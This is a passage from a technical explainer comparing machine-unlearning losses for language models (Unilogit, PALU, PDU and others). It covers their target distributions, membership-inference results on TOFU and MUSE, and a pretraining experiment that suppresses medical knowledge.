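This logit gives the token a probability of 1/V, as in a uniform distribution. Softmax then divides the remaining probability among the other tokens in their original proportions. In the Lisbon example, "Lisbon" drops to 0.001 and "Porto" rises to 0.50. With a real vocabulary, 1/V is so small that the target is almost the same as if the token had been deleted, so Unilogit has the same problem with synonyms as SHRED's simpler version.

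Vasilev and colleagues argue that the remaining logits are a good guide to what a retrained model would predict, because the forget set is small and comes from the same kind of text as the retain set. They also recalculate the target from the current model at every step, so if training brings the model closer to a retrained one, the targets should improve too.

The Unilogit paper measured the KL divergence between each model's outputs and the retrained model's on 100 forget-set samples from the MUSE news articles. Unilogit's outputs were closer to the retrained model's than those of NPO or UnDIAL, an earlier method that subtracts a fixed amount from the answer's logit. Few unlearning papers measure this distance, although matching the retrained model is the field's stated goal.

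But the assumption fails when the forget set has also influenced the other candidates. In the example, "Porto" ranks second because the original model learned that the author is Portuguese, whereas the retain model ranks "London" first. Lowering only the probability of "Lisbon" leaves a distribution that still suggests Portugal, and recalculating the distribution from the current model doesn't fix this.

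The choice of 1/V is also questionable. Vasilev and colleagues justify it partly by noting that untrained models produce nearly uniform outputs. But a retain model is trained on everything except the forget set, and it gives "Lisbon" 120 times the chance probability in the example. Unilogit also treats every token of the answer alike, which Vasilev and colleagues list as a limitation, so it pushes ordinary words such as "in" down to chance along with "Lisbon".

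On the MUSE news articles, the results for opposite targets are surprisingly similar. The maximum-entropy method in this comparison aims for a uniform distribution, as PDU does:

| Model | Forgotten knowledge | Retained knowledge | PrivLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 63.3 | 55.0 | −99.81 |
| Maximum entropy | 54.4 | 50.0 | −99.75 |
| Unilogit | 52.4 | 50.9 | −99.75 |
| Retrained model | 33.9 | 52.3 | 0 |

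Both methods removed only about a third of the excess knowledge, and the membership test still identified the articles almost perfectly. In these runs, the amount training changed the model mattered more than the target distribution. On RWKU, the benchmark about real people, maximum entropy barely lowered the model's score, from 68.4 to 68.1. Unilogit lowered it to 20.4, but the score for knowledge of related people, which the model should have kept, also fell, from 77.5 to 65.7. A stronger push towards the uniform distribution might have removed more, with some loss of other knowledge.

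### How oversuppression leaves a mark

Membership inference shows whether a method has stopped short of the retain model or gone past it. Zhai and colleagues report four such tests on TOFU, scored by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a forgotten answer looks more like training data than an unseen one. LOSS is the test of average probability described earlier, and MinK++ also takes account of the other tokens' probabilities. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with forget quality for comparison:

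| Model | LOSS | MinK++ | Forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 1.0000 | 0.9999 | about 0 |
| NPO | 0.5777 | 0.5162 | 0.6284 |
| TPO | 0.3147 | 0.2269 | 0.7216 |
| PDU | 0.4378 | 0.9103 | 0.5226 |
| PALU | 0.1434 | 0.1400 | 0.9238 |
| Retain model | 0.3620 | 0.4880 | 1.0000 |

The right goal for the AUC is the retain model's score, 0.3620. That model was trained on neither group of answers and still assigns lower probabilities to the forgotten ones, so the two groups aren't equally easy to predict. If they were, the natural goal would be 0.5, the score at which the test can't distinguish the groups.

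PALU's AUC of 0.1434 overshoots the retain model's, which is about 0.36. An AUC close to 0 reveals as much as one close to 1, because someone could reverse the test and guess that the less likely answer is the forgotten one. They would be right 86% of the time with PALU, compared with 64% with the retain model.

Zhai and colleagues prefer strong suppression to matching the retain model. This is reasonable for hazardous material, where the content is the danger and nobody needs to hide its removal. It is a worse choice for private data, because the presence of a person's record in the training set may itself be sensitive. Zhai and colleagues also present PALU's MinK++ score as a 38.3% reduction from TPO's, but both scores are below the retain model's, so the reduction moves PALU further from the goal of matching that model.

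PALU has the best forget quality in the table and one of the worst LOSS scores. These results are compatible because if training makes every city ten times less likely, the average log-probability of the forgotten answer falls, but the truth ratio used to compute forget quality doesn't change. PALU flattens plausible wrong answers together with the correct one, so forget quality can leave out much of PALU's suppression.

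Methods other than flattening can also overshoot. On Llama 2, NPO has a LOSS score of 0.17 and PALU 0.18, while the retain model has 0.36. RULE, which retrains on leaked samples, also pushed leakage far below the retain model's level.

PDU comes close to the retain model on LOSS, but MinK++ still identifies its forget set as training data, possibly because of how MinK++ is calculated. It takes how far a token's log-probability is above the average at that position and divides by the spread. Flattening shrinks both the difference and the spread. In the earlier four-token example, shrinking the final vector a hundredfold reduced C's probability from 0.64 to 0.25, but C's MinK++ score would rise from 0.65 to 1.33. Small differences that remain after flattening could therefore still identify the text. This can't be the whole explanation, because TPO doesn't flatten and scores 0.78 on the same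 test with Llama 2.

On MUSE, by contrast, PALU's negative PrivLeak scores (−45.9 on the news articles and −55.8 on the books) are signs of surviving memorization, not oversuppression. Lee and colleagues note that the retrained model's AUC is generally about 0.5. If that holds here, a forgotten news text scores as more familiar to PALU's model than an unseen one about 73% of the time. For the books, it does so about 78% of the time, barely below the original model's 79%.

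PALU can therefore suppress short answers too much and longer texts too little. In a short TOFU answer, three flattened tokens can dominate the average. A passage from a book contains many tokens that PALU leaves alone or keeps close to the original model. Flattening the marked positions more thoroughly wouldn't change them.

### Testing the losses during pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, compared PALU's loss with six others in a different setting. They suppressed medical knowledge while training models from scratch, as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge:

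1. A classifier ranked the documents in FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, by medical content. They removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the text.
2. They trained a model on the rest. Every 50 steps, they added one suppression step on the most medical of the removed documents.
3. They fine-tuned the finished model on PubMed, a collection of medical research papers. They counted how many tokens of fine-tuning it needed to predict unseen PubMed text as well as a model trained without any filtering.

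A higher token count means the knowledge is harder to acquire. In the main experiments, which used gradient ascent for the suppression steps, a model with 113 million parameters needed 3 times as many tokens as one that had only been through filtering, and a model with 1.03 billion needed 20 times as many. Applying RMU to the filtered models after training raised the count by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.5.

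Glarou and Jaggi compared the losses on the 113-million-parameter model. Besides gradient ascent, they tried:

- gradient ascent that stops once a token's probability is below 1/V;
- PALU's local loss with K = 5,000;
- maximum entropy over the whole vocabulary;
- Unilogit's loss;
- copying an early checkpoint of the same model;
- copying a smaller model trained on the filtered text.

Ordinary gradient ascent gave the best trade-off between the compute needed for fine-tuning and the loss on general text. Glarou and Jaggi suggest it works well because it only counteracts the medical predictions, while the model learns useful predictions elsewhere from the ordinary training steps in between. A loss with a fixed target adds assumptions about what the model should predict on medical text.

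The comparison is weak evidence against PALU's loss. It used one fine-tuning seed, so we don't know how much the results would vary. Glarou and Jaggi tried gradient ascent at four strengths but PALU's loss at only one. They also changed PALU's method by reselecting the top 5,000 tokens at each step, applying the loss to all the tokens marked as medical instead of the first three in a span, and leaving out the KL term that protects other text.

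The comparison also doesn't show whether local flattening is better than flattening the whole vocabulary. The model's final vector has only 640 numbers, so by the earlier argument about K and the length of that vector, perfectly flattening 5,000 tokens would normally flatten the whole vocabulary. PALU's loss and maximum entropy therefore have the same end point in this model.

A smaller experiment gives better evidence about the choice of target. When the model was trained to copy its own untrained starting point on medical text, it needed 1.04 times as many fine-tuning tokens as with filtering alone. Copying a checkpoint from 5% of the way through training raised that to 1.42 times. General loss rose about equally, by 0.08 and 0.09 respectively. An untrained model's predictions are close to uniform, while the later checkpoint has learned the most common patterns of language but little medicine.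 The result fits the argument that the predictions of a model that knows the language but not the subject are a better target than a flat distribution, but it too comes from a single seed.

None of the main interventions prevented the model from learning medicine through fine-tuning. With every method, the model reached the unfiltered model's loss within the amount of fine-tuning that Glarou and Jaggi tried. The billion-parameter model trained with gradient ascent needed 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of its original training data.

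The results also can't settle what happens when a developer applies these losses to a finished model, for three reasons:

- The filtered model had never seen most of the medical text in ordinary training, so suppression mainly had to stop it from learning. PALU has to undo something that the model has already memorized.
- Ordinary training between the suppression steps could repair the damage from gradient ascent. After training, gradient ascent has often reduced a model to repeated symbols.
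- The test measures how fast a model learns a whole field from new text. It doesn't show whether particular facts were still in the weights.

Glarou and Jaggi included one method applied after training, RMU, but it acts on internal activations. To compare the output losses fairly, someone would have to apply them all to the same finished model, tune each equally well, and repeat the fine-tuning with several seeds.

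### What a better target or a larger K could repair

Aiming for the retain model's distribution should remove the mark that oversuppression leaves. It would lower "Lisbon" to 0.12 instead of 0.001 and also move "Porto" below "London". But developers rarely have a retain model to copy. Unilogit, DUET's prompted teacher and the early checkpoint in *DETER* are all attempts to approximate one.

With TOFU, researchers could train an unlearned model to match a real retain model's exact probabilities on the forget set, then test it with reworded questions, the logit lens and further training. If the facts still came back, the problem would be training on the outputs to a fixed set of questions, and no target distribution could fix it.

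Flattening more tokens (a larger K) can help with failures at the positions where the loss acts. The larger set can include synonyms, alternative spellings and closely related tokens that would otherwise gain the lost probability or reveal the answer. A larger K can also remove clues from the tail of the distribution, but once K reaches the number of dimensions in the final vector, adding more tokens should make little difference.

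Other failures don't depend on K. If the model can finish a name once someone supplies the opening, the loss has to cover more positions. If a reworded question brings back the answer, training has to cover more questions. A larger K also doesn't make training remove the fact from earlier layers or avoid the shared directions that make relearning quick. And it can make oversuppression easier to detect, because it pushes more of the plausible answers below the probability a retain model would give them.
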